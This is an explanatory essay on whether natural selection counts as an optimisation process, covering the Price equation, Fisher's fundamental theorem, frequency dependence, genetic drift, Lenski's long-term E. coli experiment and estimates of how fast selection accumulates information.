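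This argument does not require fitness to be represented anywhere. It would be weaker, however, if selection on our ancestors had kept changing direction, because human desires would then have had no steady target to miss. The commenter replies that cycles have little to do with the human case, since the drives behind love and friendship were stable in early human evolution. Fowler's argument about moving targets therefore has to be checked against the history of each trait, and the evolution of lizards' throats provides little evidence about human desires.

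### Evolution as a selection effect

Neil Warren goes further than Fowler and denies, in *Evolution is an observation, not a process*, that evolution exerts any optimisation pressure. He says Darwin noticed a selection effect, and that "there isn't even a process". He rejects the usual view, which he compares to a toaster that takes in genes and turns out fitter ones. DNA, he argues, has no level of fitness written into it, and nothing in the system tries to be fit. Genes that help their carriers survive are simply the ones we find.

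Warren also argues that people see purpose in nature because seeing it quickly helped our ancestors survive. They needed to recognise, for example, that a wolf's fangs were for biting them. When pressed to say what evolution maximises, the believer in Warren's dialogue suggests numbers, then resources, then power, but cannot defend any of them as a measure of which species is most successful.

Warren calls all this "selection bias", a term that usually refers to a fault in how someone collects a sample. A researcher who weighs only people leaving a gym will misjudge the average adult's weight, and weighing everyone corrects the mistake. But counting every wolf would not make the long legs disappear, because the population itself has changed.

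Warren could also mean that the world does the filtering and observers find what is left. This is closer to the truth, but it leaves out inheritance. A single round of filtering can only keep things that already exist, and an eye would almost never arise by luck alone. Selection can build one because each round starts from the offspring of the last round's survivors.

A commenter called Razied asked Warren whether he would count any physical process as optimisation. Razied wrote that the world is ultimately only quantum fields, yet people can pick out parts of it that behave like optimisation. Evolution seemed to Razied to be one of them, with an objective that changes slowly over time. Warren replied that one could say gravity "optimizes for the creation of stars" from clouds of hydrogen, and predict very accurately what the clouds will do. He thought evolution was similar but much more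 complicated.

The comparison undermines his original claim. Gravity forms stars, because without it the clouds of hydrogen would drift apart. Yet hydrogen atoms have no "level of starness" written into them, and none of them tries to become part of a star. The reasoning in his essay therefore implies that gravity does not form stars, and that astronomers merely observe where hydrogen happens to have collected. Natural selection, like gravity, has an effect of its own. If every variant had the same expected number of descendants, only chance would change how common each one was.

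Another commenter concluded that natural selection is an active force, "as much so as gravity". That goes a little too far, because selection adds no push of its own. A hawk catches a slow pigeon because the hawk is hungry and fast. Selection is more like gas pressure, which can move a piston even though it consists only of molecules hitting the walls of a container. In the same way, births and deaths are all that selection consists of, and together they can lengthen a population's legs.

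Warren appears to have written in a later comment, "I think I'm wrong about this." He had written the essay for a friend who talked as if evolution had intentions, and he was right that it has none. He was also right that anyone who calls something an optimisation process should be able to say what it optimises. If clouds of hydrogen qualify, we learn very little about evolution from the term until someone says what evolution optimises.

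### An exchange over Okasha's book

The disagreement came up again when Kristian Rönn called evolution "a universal optimization algorithm" in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*. He meant that it applies to companies, countries and ideas as well as organisms, provided that they vary, some variants survive better than others, and successful traits persist. One of his examples is social media, where platforms soon copy a rival's feature if it keeps users scrolling.

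A commenter replied that evolution is not an optimisation algorithm, and that the philosopher Samir Okasha discusses this common misconception in his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. Another commenter checked the book and reported that it never uses the word "algorithm" but does describe selection as "obviously [to some degree] an optimizing process" (the commenter apparently added the bracketed words). On this reading, Okasha accepts that selection is an optimising process, though he describes various limits on how close evolution comes to the best solution and warns that talk of optimisation can mislead.

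The first commenter might have meant that an algorithm is a set of exact instructions. Programmers write evolutionary algorithms, which include a formula for scoring candidates and a rule for choosing which to copy, whereas a forest follows no instructions. But the next person to reply treated "process" and "algorithm" as more or less interchangeable. If the two sides disagreed only about the meaning of "algorithm", Okasha's book could not have settled it. His own view of what selection maximises is more qualified than either quotation from the thread suggests.

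The discussion then moved towards Warren's position. One participant wrote that, strictly speaking, natural selection and fitness do not exist, and there are only patterns of physical objects that become more or less common. They added that it is practically impossible to discuss physical systems without some language of purpose. Another participant agreed, and compared describing biology in terms of chemistry to describing a computer program by listing its logic gates, which could be complete but useless to someone who wanted to know what the program does.

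### What is verbal and what is factual

Two biologists could agree on every birth, death and mutation in a flock of pigeons over a century and still disagree about whether an optimiser must be separate from the thing it improves, whether it must represent its objective, and whether a process without instructions is an algorithm. Observing more pigeons would not settle these disagreements, so they are about the meanings of words. The choice of definition can still matter, because an engineer who hopes to edit an AI's goal needs to know whether there is a representation to edit.

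The biologists could use the records to check whether any one quantity, such as average fitness, rose with every generation. Fowler's argument about cycles is therefore partly factual. If selection returns a flock to exactly the mixture of pigeons it started with, no quantity that depends only on the mixture can have risen at every step. Whether such a flock is "optimising" is again a matter of definition.

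A steady rise would not be enough to show optimisation either, because under the broad definition the biologists would also have to disturb the flock and see whether the quantity recovered. The water in a bath rises steadily while the tap is on, but if someone pulls out the plug, the tap does not open further to make up for the loss.

How efficient selection is depends on what we count. Selection loses nearly all the small improvements that arise, yet male dung flies gain eggs at close to the best possible rate, according to the model of their mating. A process can waste most of its opportunities and still get close to an optimum if it has enough time and the optimum doesn't move.

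## Whether natural selection maximises anything

Biologists who study animal behaviour often assume that natural selection maximises fitness, but most population geneticists doubt it. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016) quotes ecology textbooks that state the assumption outright. It contrasts them with the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, who considered hill-climbing metaphors "too crude" for real genetics.

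Birch, a philosopher of biology, found four meanings in the claim that natural selection maximises fitness. The claim can be about the average fitness of a population or the fitness of each organism, and in either case it can describe the direction of change or the point where change stops.

| | Which way selection pushes | Where the population comes to rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | The average rises | The average is as high as it can be |
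| Each organism's fitness | Organisms get closer to the best trait available to them | Every organism has the best trait available to it |

In the picture of a population climbing a fitness landscape, average fitness rises. The predictions for dung flies and fig wasps depend only on each organism ending up with roughly the best trait available. One of these claims can be true when the other is false.

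### When average fitness has to rise

Average fitness must rise if every type has a fixed fitness and offspring are exact copies of their parents. Suppose a bacterial population has equal numbers of three types, which leave one, two and three offspring per cell, so the average is 2. In the next generation the three types make up 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 of the population, and the average rises to 2.33, then to 2.57 a generation later.

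To see why this always happens, let type *i* have a share *pᵢ* and a fitness *wᵢ*, and write w̄ for the average fitness. The type's share in the next generation is *pᵢwᵢ*/w̄, so the new average is the sum of *pᵢwᵢ*²/w̄ over all types. Subtracting the old average gives:

w̄′ − w̄ = (Σpᵢwᵢ² − w̄²) / w̄ = Var(w) / w̄

The top of the fraction is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which is the variance in fitness. For the three types of bacteria, the variance is 0.67, and dividing by 2 gives the rise of 0.33. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when all the bacteria have the same fitness.

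*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the same result and adds that the average stops rising once only the fittest of the original types remain. The average for our bacteria therefore approaches 3 and stays there, even if a type that left four offspring was possible. A better type has to come from mutation, but mutation also means the average can fall. Once every bacterium leaves three offspring, the variance is zero and selection no longer raises the average, so a harmful mutation lowers it.

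### The Price equation

George Price, an American chemist who took up population genetics in London, published an equation in 1970 that also covers the unfavourable cases. It applies to any trait *z* that we can measure:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

The left side is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. The first term on the right, Cov(w, z), describes sorting. It is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The second term, E(wΔz), describes what happens in inheritance. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its offspring, and E(wΔz) averages this over all parents, giving more weight to those with more offspring.

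Suppose half the wolves in a population have legs 80 cm long and leave one pup each, while the other half have legs 84 cm long and leave three. The covariance between leg length and number of pups is 2 and average fitness is 2, so the first term is 1 cm. If pups have exactly their parents' legs, the average rises from 82 to 83 cm. But if the pups of long-legged wolves grow legs 2 cm shorter than their parents', the second term is −1.5 cm. The average then falls to 81.5 cm, although the long-legged wolves left three times as many pups.

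The equation follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any population, including one in which nothing adapts. We can apply it to fitness itself by replacing *z* with *w*. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so the first term becomes Var(w)/w̄, the same as the rise in the favourable case. The second term measures how far offspring differ from their parents in fitness. If it is negative and large enough to outweigh the first, average fitness falls.

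### A prisoner's dilemma

Offspring can inherit everything from their parents and still have a different fitness, because the animals around them have changed. Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are.

The prisoner's dilemma from game theory is a simple case. Each animal meets one partner at random and either cooperates or defects, as its parent did. Two cooperators leave three offspring each, and two defectors leave one each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves five and the cooperator leaves none.

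If *x* is the share of cooperators, a cooperator leaves 3*x* offspring on average. A defector leaves 5*x* + (1 − *x*), which simplifies to 1 + 4*x*. The defector's advantage is therefore 1 + *x*, which is positive whatever the mixture. The population average is 1 + 3*x* − *x*².

| Share of cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
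| 75% | 2.25 | 4.00 | 2.69 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

As defectors take over, average fitness falls from 3 to 1, so a population that used to triple every generation now only replaces itself. If frost then killed a tenth of the young in every generation, the defectors would slowly die out, while a population of cooperators would still grow 2.7-fold each generation.

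The Price equation splits this fall in average fitness into two terms. The first is the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. When half the population are cooperators, it is 0.5625/2.25, or +0.25. The share of cooperators then drops to a third, and average fitness drops from 2.25 to 1.89, a change of −0.36, so the second term must be −0.61. It is negative because both types now meet more defectors than their parents did, which lowers average fitness by more than selection raised it.

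This refutes the claim that selection always raises average fitness, since nothing else is acting on the population. But each defector is doing the best it can, because switching to cooperation would leave it with no offspring instead of one. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Selection has brought average fitness to its lowest possible value in this game while maximising each animal's fitness given what the others do.

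### Fisher's fundamental theorem

R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930, seems to contradict this. It states that the rate of increase in a population's fitness equals its genetic variance in fitness. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. Sewall Wright took the theorem to mean that populations climb to peaks of fitness by the steepest route. Fisher vigorously rejected this reading, and in 1941 he constructed an example in which average fitness falls.

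Price proposed a solution to the puzzle in 1972. He interpreted the theorem as describing only part of the change in average fitness, the part that would occur if genes became more or less common but their effects on fitness stayed the same.

A market stall provides a rough analogy. On Monday a fruit seller sells 100 melons at £3 each and takes £300. On Tuesday he sells 150, but the glut pushes the price down to £1.50, so he takes £225. At Monday's price, the extra 50 melons would have brought in another £150. That £150 corresponds to the quantity in Fisher's theorem, which is the +0.25 in the prisoner's dilemma. It is positive even though the seller's takings fell by £75.

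For sexual species, Fisher needed a way to give each version of a gene its own effect on fitness. He defined its average effect, which is roughly how much fitness would change if we gave a random individual one more copy. Adding up the average effects of an individual's genes gives a prediction of its fitness, and the variance of these predictions is the additive genetic variance. In discrete generations, the theorem is:

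partial change in average fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

*Causal attribution by the chain rule* treats this as the first of two parts of a sum. The first part comes from changes in gene frequencies while the genes' average effects stay fixed, and the second comes from changes in those average effects.

Everyone in this debate accepts the mathematics, but they disagree about whether the partial change is the part that natural selection causes. Grafen, an Oxford biologist, thinks it is. According to *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, he thinks the point of the theorem is that it combines a definition of fitness with a proof that selection always improves it. *The purpose of adaptation* likewise treats the theorem as the formal basis for the view that organisms will appear to have the purpose of maximising their fitness, even if they never do so perfectly.

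The mathematical geneticist Warren Ewens rejects this interpretation, and Price himself had doubts by the end of his paper. Birch agrees with them, because selection often changes the average effects of genes as well as their frequencies. The fruit seller brought the extra melons, so he also caused the lower price. In the same way, the spread of defectors left every animal with worse partners.

Samir Okasha has suggested repairing the argument by reading the theorem as describing selection "acting in a constant environment", where a gene's environment includes all the other genes in the population. Birch replies that this leaves the claim empty in the difficult cases, because selection cannot spread defectors without changing that environment. Birch's reply seems right. The theorem is sound, but it cannot show that selection pushes average fitness up.

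A weaker result holds even in the prisoner's dilemma. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) proves that variance in fitness determines how fast the mixture of types changes, whether or not the change is an improvement. A population that is half defectors has a large variance in fitness and changes quickly, though for the worse.

Fisher did not expect wild species to become steadily fitter in the sense of leaving more surviving offspring. If individuals left an average of 1.01 surviving offspring each, a population would grow about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations, and no species can sustain that growth. Fisher therefore held that crowding and a deteriorating environment offset the gains from selection. *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) extends this account with terms for mutation and for stabilising selection, which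 favours intermediate values of a trait.

### Genes that depend on one another

Sexual reproduction causes another problem, because parents cannot pass on their whole combination of genes. The gene behind sickle-cell anaemia is the textbook example. One copy of the sickle-cell version gives some protection against malaria, but two copies cause severe disease. Suppose that, where malaria is common, people have a fitness of 0.9 with no copies, 1.0 with one and 0.2 with two.

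With random mating, selection brings the sickle-cell version to one ninth of all copies of the gene and holds it there. About 79% of people then have no sickle-cell copy, 20% have one and 1% have two. So even at this equilibrium, four fifths of people lack the best available combination, which is one copy of each version.

That combination also could not persist in everyone. If everyone had one copy, a quarter of the children would have none and another quarter would have two. Average fitness would fall from 1.0 to 0.775 in one generation.

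At the resting point, both versions of the gene have the same average fitness, about 0.911, so neither can spread. The additive variance is zero even though people still differ in fitness. Average fitness is also as high as random mating allows, the opposite of what happens in the prisoner's dilemma. This agrees with the general result that, for one gene with fixed fitnesses, random mating and selection only on survival, average fitness rises and the stable resting points are its maxima.

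The result does not extend to two genes. Suppose each animal has one copy of a gene that shapes a lock and one copy of a gene that shapes a key, and that animals whose lock and key don't match leave half as many offspring. Half the population has the old lock and key, and the other half has the new lock and key. Every animal's pair matches, so none has an advantage.

If the animals mate at random and the two genes are inherited independently, half of all matings are between the old kind and the new kind. Half the offspring of those matings get a mismatched pair, which is a quarter of the next generation, so average fitness falls by an eighth. Selection can favour a gene only for how well its present carriers do, and a gene that works well in a parent may be paired with one it doesn't match in the offspring.

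Such losses can be permanent. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a two-gene model in which average fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any peak. He concluded that the idea of a fitness landscape was mistaken. Ewens and the mathematician Samuel Karlin later found similar results. These models show that selection can lower average fitness or leave it stuck below a peak, but not how often this happens in nature.

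### Cycles and low points

Frequency dependence can also keep a population from settling into a stable state. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that male side-blotched lizards, the species in Fowler's argument about cycles, play a version of rock-paper-scissors. Orange-throated males are aggressive and take over the territories of blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males look like females and slip past the orange males to mate. Blue males guard their mates closely, which makes it harder for yellow males to mate with them. Each colour can therefore spread when the colour it beats is common, and as it becomes common itself, the colour that beats it can spread.

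As an invented example, suppose a male has two offspring if he meets a male of the colour he beats, one if he meets his own colour, and none if he meets the colour that beats him. If 50% of males are orange, 30% blue and 20% yellow, their fitnesses are 1.1, 0.7 and 1.2. In the next generation, 55% are orange, 21% blue and 24% yellow. Average fitness is 1 in both generations, but orange's fitness has dropped to 0.97, so its share of the population now starts to fall.

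Every encounter between two males produces two offspring in total, so the average is always exactly one per male. Fisher's partial change is positive in every generation in which the colours differ in fitness, but average fitness never rises. The colours also cannot be ranked consistently by fitness, because orange beats blue, blue beats yellow and yellow beats orange.

Selection can also lead a population to a trait that is worse than the nearby alternatives, and keep it there for some time. Imagine birds on an island where most seeds are medium-sized. At first, selection favours medium beaks. But once every bird has one, they compete fiercely for medium seeds, and a bird with a slightly larger or smaller beak does better. Biologists call this an evolutionary branching point, because the population may then split into large-beaked and small-beaked groups.

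### When chance outweighs selection

All of these calculations leave out genetic drift, which also limits what selection can achieve. Selection needs roughly 1/*s* generations to make a variant with an advantage *s* much more common. In a population with *N* copies of the gene, chance alone takes roughly *N* generations to carry a common variant to fixation or loss. Selection and drift are therefore about equally strong when *N* × *s* is near 1.

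Motoo Kimura, a Japanese geneticist, worked out the probability that a single new copy eventually takes over:

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

In a population with 100 copies of the gene, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2.3% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a mutation with no effect and 0.3% for one with a 1% disadvantage. If harmful mutations arise more than about seven times as often as helpful ones of the same size, more of them will take over, and the population will gradually get worse. With 10,000 copies, the helpful mutation still has about a 2% chance, but the harmful one has practically none.

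Selection therefore cannot fine-tune traits in small populations. In a population with 10,000 copies of a gene, selection has little effect on fitness differences much smaller than one part in 10,000. A trait may remain slightly worse than the best possible version indefinitely, even if the environment never changes.

### Lenski's bacteria

The longest-running laboratory test of these ideas began in 1988, when the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. As he explains in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, the bacteria are strictly asexual, and new mutations supply all the variation. They live in flasks on a small amount of glucose. Every day, someone moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations.

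The conditions are close to the favourable case, with faithful inheritance, large populations and an environment that the researchers hold constant. The researchers also freeze samples every 500 generations. These bacteria revive when thawed, so later generations can compete directly with their own ancestors. A harmless genetic marker turns one competitor's colonies red and the other's white, and the researchers count the colonies before and after the competition. They define fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates over that period.

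In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues compared two curves with the first 50,000 generations of results. One levels off at 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness. The other keeps rising, but more and more slowly, and has the equation:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

Here *t* is the number of generations. By this formula, fitness is 1.46 after 10,000 generations, 1.66 after 40,000 and 1.72 after 60,000, and would reach about 2.25 after a million. The gains slow partly because a helpful mutation tends to add less in bacteria that are already fit, and partly because lineages with different helpful mutations compete with one another.

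In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues tested the two curves against data from another 10,000 generations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations. They left out the other three because those populations either no longer formed colonies that could be counted reliably or had evolved to consume citrate, a chemical in the medium that the ancestor could not use.

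Fitness rose in all nine populations between generations 40,000 and 60,000, by an average of 5.1%. The curve with a ceiling had predicted 1.3% and the curve without one 3.9%. The bacteria were still improving after more than 50,000 generations in the same simple environment, so selection had raised their fitness without yet maximising it. The results don't prove that there is no ceiling, since the gains could still level off later.

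The experiment also tests whether fitness works like rock-paper-scissors, as it does in the lizards. If it did, descendants could repeatedly beat their immediate predecessors without becoming any better against the original ancestor. In an earlier study, Arjan de Visser and Lenski ran hundreds of competitions among 21 samples from one population and found no significant departure from a consistent ranking.

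But the measure that rises is success in competition. A bacterium from generation 60,000 would quickly displace its ancestor, though its own population is no more abundant than the ancestor's. *The stagnation paradox* corrects a common belief that the evolved bacteria simply grow faster than the ancestor when each has a flask to itself. The original researchers reported that the evolved populations, grown separately, yield fewer but larger cells than the ancestor. Each population still grows a hundredfold per day, because that is how much the experimenters dilute it.

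Even in these flasks, selection has not always produced a single winning lineage. *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations* (Good, McDonald and colleagues, 2017) sequenced samples from all twelve populations every 500 generations and found that most populations had split into lineages that coexisted for long periods while each kept evolving.

*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* describes two such types, one with large colonies and one with small, that have coexisted for more than 14,000 generations without a third type replacing them both. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* attributes this kind of coexistence mainly to ecological interactions, and notes that in one population each of two lineages is known to do better when it is rare. The bacteria created this frequency dependence themselves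 by changing their environment, so their fitnesses did not stay fixed even where everything else was kept constant.

The populations had reached 73,500 generations when the laboratory froze them because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Organisms as maximisers

Average fitness is thus an unreliable guide to what selection does. Grafen's main project, Formal Darwinism, is about individual organisms instead. Ecologists treat an animal as if it were trying to maximise its fitness, and Grafen wants to justify this with proofs that connect changes in gene frequencies to the mathematics economists use for rational choice.

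In that mathematics, an agent has a set of options and a quantity to maximise. For a wolf, the options might be all its feasible leg lengths, and the quantity is its expected fitness relative to the population. Grafen says there is "scope for selection" if individuals differ in fitness, so that some heritable property could become more common. There is "potential for positive selection" if some feasible trait would spread if it appeared. He proves that every organism has the best feasible trait exactly when there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection.

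The proofs require the strong assumptions that there is no mutation, genes pass fairly to offspring, and all the organisms face the same problem. Grafen's first version also excluded social behaviour. He later included it by replacing an animal's own reproduction with inclusive fitness, which also counts the animal's effects on its relatives' reproduction. Work on frequency dependence is still largely unfinished, though other biologists have proposed treating the current mixture of traits as part of the environment.

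Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they show where populations reach equilibrium. A population in which everyone has one copy of the sickle-cell gene meets Grafen's conditions, since all its members are equally fit and no feasible trait would be better. But half of their children inherit either no copy or two, and are less fit. The mixture that does persist fails the conditions, because people differ in fitness and a gene that protected everyone against malaria without causing disease would spread. Grafen himself has drawn attention to such cases and admits that they may "call into question the meaning and value of the links".

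The biologist Peter Hammerstein thinks the idea can still hold once mutation is taken into account. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before the last one. The sickle-cell mixture would be a temporary stop, where the population stays until a mutation protects against malaria without causing sickle-cell disease. At the final stop, no feasible mutant can do better, so every organism is doing the best it can given what the others do.

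A population gets that far only if suitable mutations arise and selection favours the same traits for long enough. If malaria disappeared from a region after a few thousand years, selection there would start to favour different traits before the population had arrived.

Okasha draws a related distinction in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. A biologist can treat an organism as an agent whose goal is its own fitness, or can treat natural selection itself as an agent, often called Mother Nature, that chooses among variants for some purpose. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concludes that one of these ways of thinking can be justified without the other. Okasha thinks organisms are the best candidates for agents, because the parts of an organism generally work together towards its reproduction. But he warns against presuming that selection typically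 produces such well-adapted organisms, because the models in which it does so rely on restrictive assumptions.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector behaves just like an agent that pursues its own fitness, but an agent that wanted a fit population would hardly let defectors spread, as natural selection does. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a post on the Alignment Forum about a later paper by Okasha, notes that biologists who treat things "as if" they were agents usually do so with organisms, and sometimes with genes or groups, but typically not with the evolutionary process.

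In a review of Okasha's book, Gardner (2019) defends biologists who look for optimal traits, which they can do without believing that any trait is perfect. They must specify an agent and its goal, because a trait that is best for an individual may be bad for its group. Gardner thinks evolutionary theory can guide this choice. He and Okasha need not disagree much on that point, since a well-chosen agent and goal can lead to accurate predictions about an animal even if no quantity increases in every population.

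Birch suggests giving up the search for a universal rule and instead asking what we can infer about an organism's past from its nearly optimal traits. Selection maximises fitness only under special conditions, so if an organism has such a trait, those conditions probably held in its past. Male dung flies, for example, copulate for close to the time that would let them fertilise the most eggs. A biologist could then ask how long males have competed for females in the way they do now, and whether copulation time depends on genes that selection can change separately.

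## How blind search compares with planning

Natural selection works without predicting the effects of a change in advance. A superintelligence would plan better than any human, so evolution's successes and failures may be a poor guide to what one could do. Yudkowsky takes this view in his 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*.

His case rests on three handicaps of natural selection. It has no foresight. Most lineages cannot copy one another's designs, so foxes gain nothing when hawks evolve better eyes. Each step also has to be useful immediately, or at least do little harm, before the next can build on it. Engineers have none of these handicaps. The Wright brothers, who made bicycles, used chains to drive the propellers of their first aeroplane.

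Yudkowsky repeats part of the essay in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), where he says that, according to biologists, a freely rotating wheel has evolved only three times. He also recalls the biologist Cynthia Kenyon telling him that an hour of a graduate student's work can achieve what a billion years of evolution could not.

The route of the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the voice box muscles, is a well-known result of the third handicap. In a giraffe the nerve runs from the brain down the whole neck, loops round a large artery near the heart and climbs back up to the throat, a path of more than four metres and many times the length of a direct route. In the fish-like ancestors of land animals, the corresponding nerve passed behind an artery on a short path to the gills. As necks lengthened and the heart moved away from the head, the nerve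 stayed hooked round the artery and stretched. Each extra centimetre did little harm, whereas a shorter route would have required the embryo to grow the nerve on the other side of the artery. The palaeontologist Mathew Wedel calculated in 2012 that the same detour gave the longest-necked dinosaurs nerve cells at least 28 metres long.

### Copying between lineages and crossing valleys

Bacteria are a large exception to the rule about copying, because they can take up genes from other species. *Cells as the first data scientists* lists this process, called horizontal gene transfer, with mutation and recombination as a main source of new genetic sequences. The ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen shows how much time it can save. In Lenski's flasks, where the bacteria had no other species to copy from, only one of the twelve populations evolved this ability, after more than 30,000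 generations. Outside the laboratory, some strains of the same species have it because they carry a small ring of DNA that probably came from other bacteria.

Complex organisms have occasionally acquired a whole working system from another organism. Brette's *What is computational neuroscience?* gives the example of mitochondria, which supply most of our cells' energy and descend from free-living cells that other cells captured. He doubts that "optimisation" describes such an event well.

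The rule that every step must increase fitness also has exceptions. Populations can sometimes cross a fitness valley, where the intermediate forms are less fit than those on either side. In a small population, a slightly harmful mutation occasionally takes over by drift, which carries the population to the bottom of a shallow valley, and selection can then push it up the other side. In a large population, a second mutation may arise in one of the few carriers of the first before they die out, and the two together can complete the crossing. Both routes work only for valleys that are shallow or narrow.

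### How fast selection accumulates information

We can measure how much selection achieves in bits, where each bit rules out half of the possibilities. If one individual in a haploid population of 10,000 has a new variant, then without selection each of the 10,000 copies of the gene is equally likely to eventually take over. Narrowing 10,000 copies to one takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, halvings, so selection that makes the new variant certain to take over achieves about 13.3 bits.

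With a 1% advantage, the variant takes about 1,850 generations to go from odds of 1:9,999 to odds of 9,999:1. That is one bit every 139 generations, or every 3,500 years for a species with 25-year generations.

Even this overstates selection's contribution, because a new copy usually dies out by chance. A 1% advantage raises the copy's chance of taking over from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50. That increase is a factor of about 200, or 7.6 bits, and the other 5.7 bits come from luck.

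A wolf's legs, eyesight and resistance to disease can all improve over the same period, which makes evolution much faster than it would be if variants had to spread one after another. It is hard to determine how many genes selection can act on at once.

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky tried to calculate the most information that natural selection can add per generation. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection keeps one child in eight, which is three bits. He estimated the limit for mammals at about one bit per generation, across all the genes in the whole population.

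He then calculated how much useful DNA this could protect from copying errors. Each harmful mutation eventually causes one death or failure to breed, because a milder mutation spreads to more individuals before it kills one. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base (one letter of the sequence) in 100 million per generation. Yudkowsky concluded that selection could maintain at most about 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

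Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check the argument, and it did not give the expected result. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. For an error rate of 1 in 10⁸, that would be roughly 10¹⁶ bases, millions of times more than the 3 billion in the human genome. Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay and asked readers not to cite his calculation.

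According to LessWrong's summary of the discussion, the mistake is overlooking that one death can remove many mutations, even though one mutation may cause one death. Suppose that individuals carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average, and the worse half of the population has roughly 100 more than the better half. If only the better half breeds, selection removes dozens of mutations per individual in a single generation. Also according to the summary, this mistake in the calculation does not show that our genome contains more than 25 megabytes of information.

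### Why sex raises the limit

The physicist David MacKay had already used similar reasoning to explain the advantage of sex. For example, suppose a population has 10,000 individuals with 10,000 genes each, and every gene has a good and a bad version that are equally common. The average individual has 5,000 good versions, and chance variation puts most between 4,900 and 5,100. In each generation, only the half with the most good versions breed.

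If the individuals copy themselves without mutation, selection can only find the best one already present, which has about 5,190 good versions. If selection removes half of the remaining variants each generation, this takes about 13 generations, corresponding to the same 13.3 bits as before. After that, all the individuals are identical, and further improvement requires new mutations.

Now suppose they mate at random and their genes mix freely. The better half have about 40 more good versions than average, so the next generation starts with an average of 5,040. Mixing also makes some offspring better than either parent, and selection still has nearly as much variation to work with as before. Over a few hundred generations, the average can rise until almost everyone has nearly all 10,000 good versions, far more than any individual in the original population had.

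In MacKay's argument, the gain per generation grows with the square root of the number of genes. This result assumes that each good version of a gene adds the same amount to fitness whatever the other genes are, and that selection removes exactly the worse half of the population. Neither assumption is very realistic. Where genes work only in particular combinations, like the lock and key, mixing can destroy good combinations as well as create them.

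A more general limit comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probable outcomes away from what mutation and drift alone would produce. They prove that the number of bits a population gains in one generation cannot exceed

*k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is the population size and *C* is a measure of how much individuals differ in relative fitness. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. Earlier theorists had put the limit at about *C* alone, so the new one is higher by a factor of *N*.

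A population gets close to this limit only if selection on each gene is weak. Suppose only the carrier of a new variant can breed. The variant takes over in one generation, and in a population of 10,000 both the gain and the cost *C* are 13.3 bits, so the population gains one bit per unit of cost. With very weak selection, it can gain up to 10,000 bits per unit. Most of the cost of strong selection comes from making a variant take over quickly, but only the takeover itself counts as information.

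Hledík and colleagues also simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes each, where the good version of each gene raised fitness by 1%. Selection on each gene was so weak that the gene held less than a tenth of a bit, but together the genes held 88 bits. By the researchers' formula, a population with the effective size often given for humans (10,000) could in principle gain 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some may have reversed earlier gains.

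The theory therefore allows anything from one bit every hundred generations to hundreds of bits per generation. It no longer supports the claim that evolution must be slow, so any argument that planning is better has to be based on how selection searches.

### Orgel's rule

Biologists attribute the rule that "evolution is cleverer than you are" to the chemist Leslie Orgel. He meant it as a warning to biologists, not as a claim that evolution thinks. If they cannot imagine how a trait could evolve, or what use it could have, that is only weak evidence that there is no answer. Very small dung flies, for example, seemed to stop copulating too soon until anatomists worked out the route that sperm take inside the female.

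The rule is compatible with evolution being a crude method of search, since it compares the results of billions of years with one person's guesses. But there is also a case that the method is better than its critics think, and it starts with the number of trials. William Whitman and colleagues estimated in 1998 that about 1.7 × 10³⁰ new bacteria and similar cells form on Earth every year. A typical bacterium miscopies about one base in 5 billion. If all these cells had the same genome, we could expect particular changes to arise together in a single cell division this often:

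| Specific changes needed at once | Expected frequency on Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 10²⁰ times a year |
| 2 | About 8 billion times a year |
| 3 | Once every 2 years |
| 4 | Once every 30 billion years |

Evolution can test each individual change and each pair of changes an enormous number of times, and that may be enough if the intermediate forms survive. But if four changes are useless or fatal unless they occur together, all the microbes on Earth would probably not produce the combination in a period as long as the present age of the universe. A biologist who knows which four bases to change can order the altered gene from a supplier.

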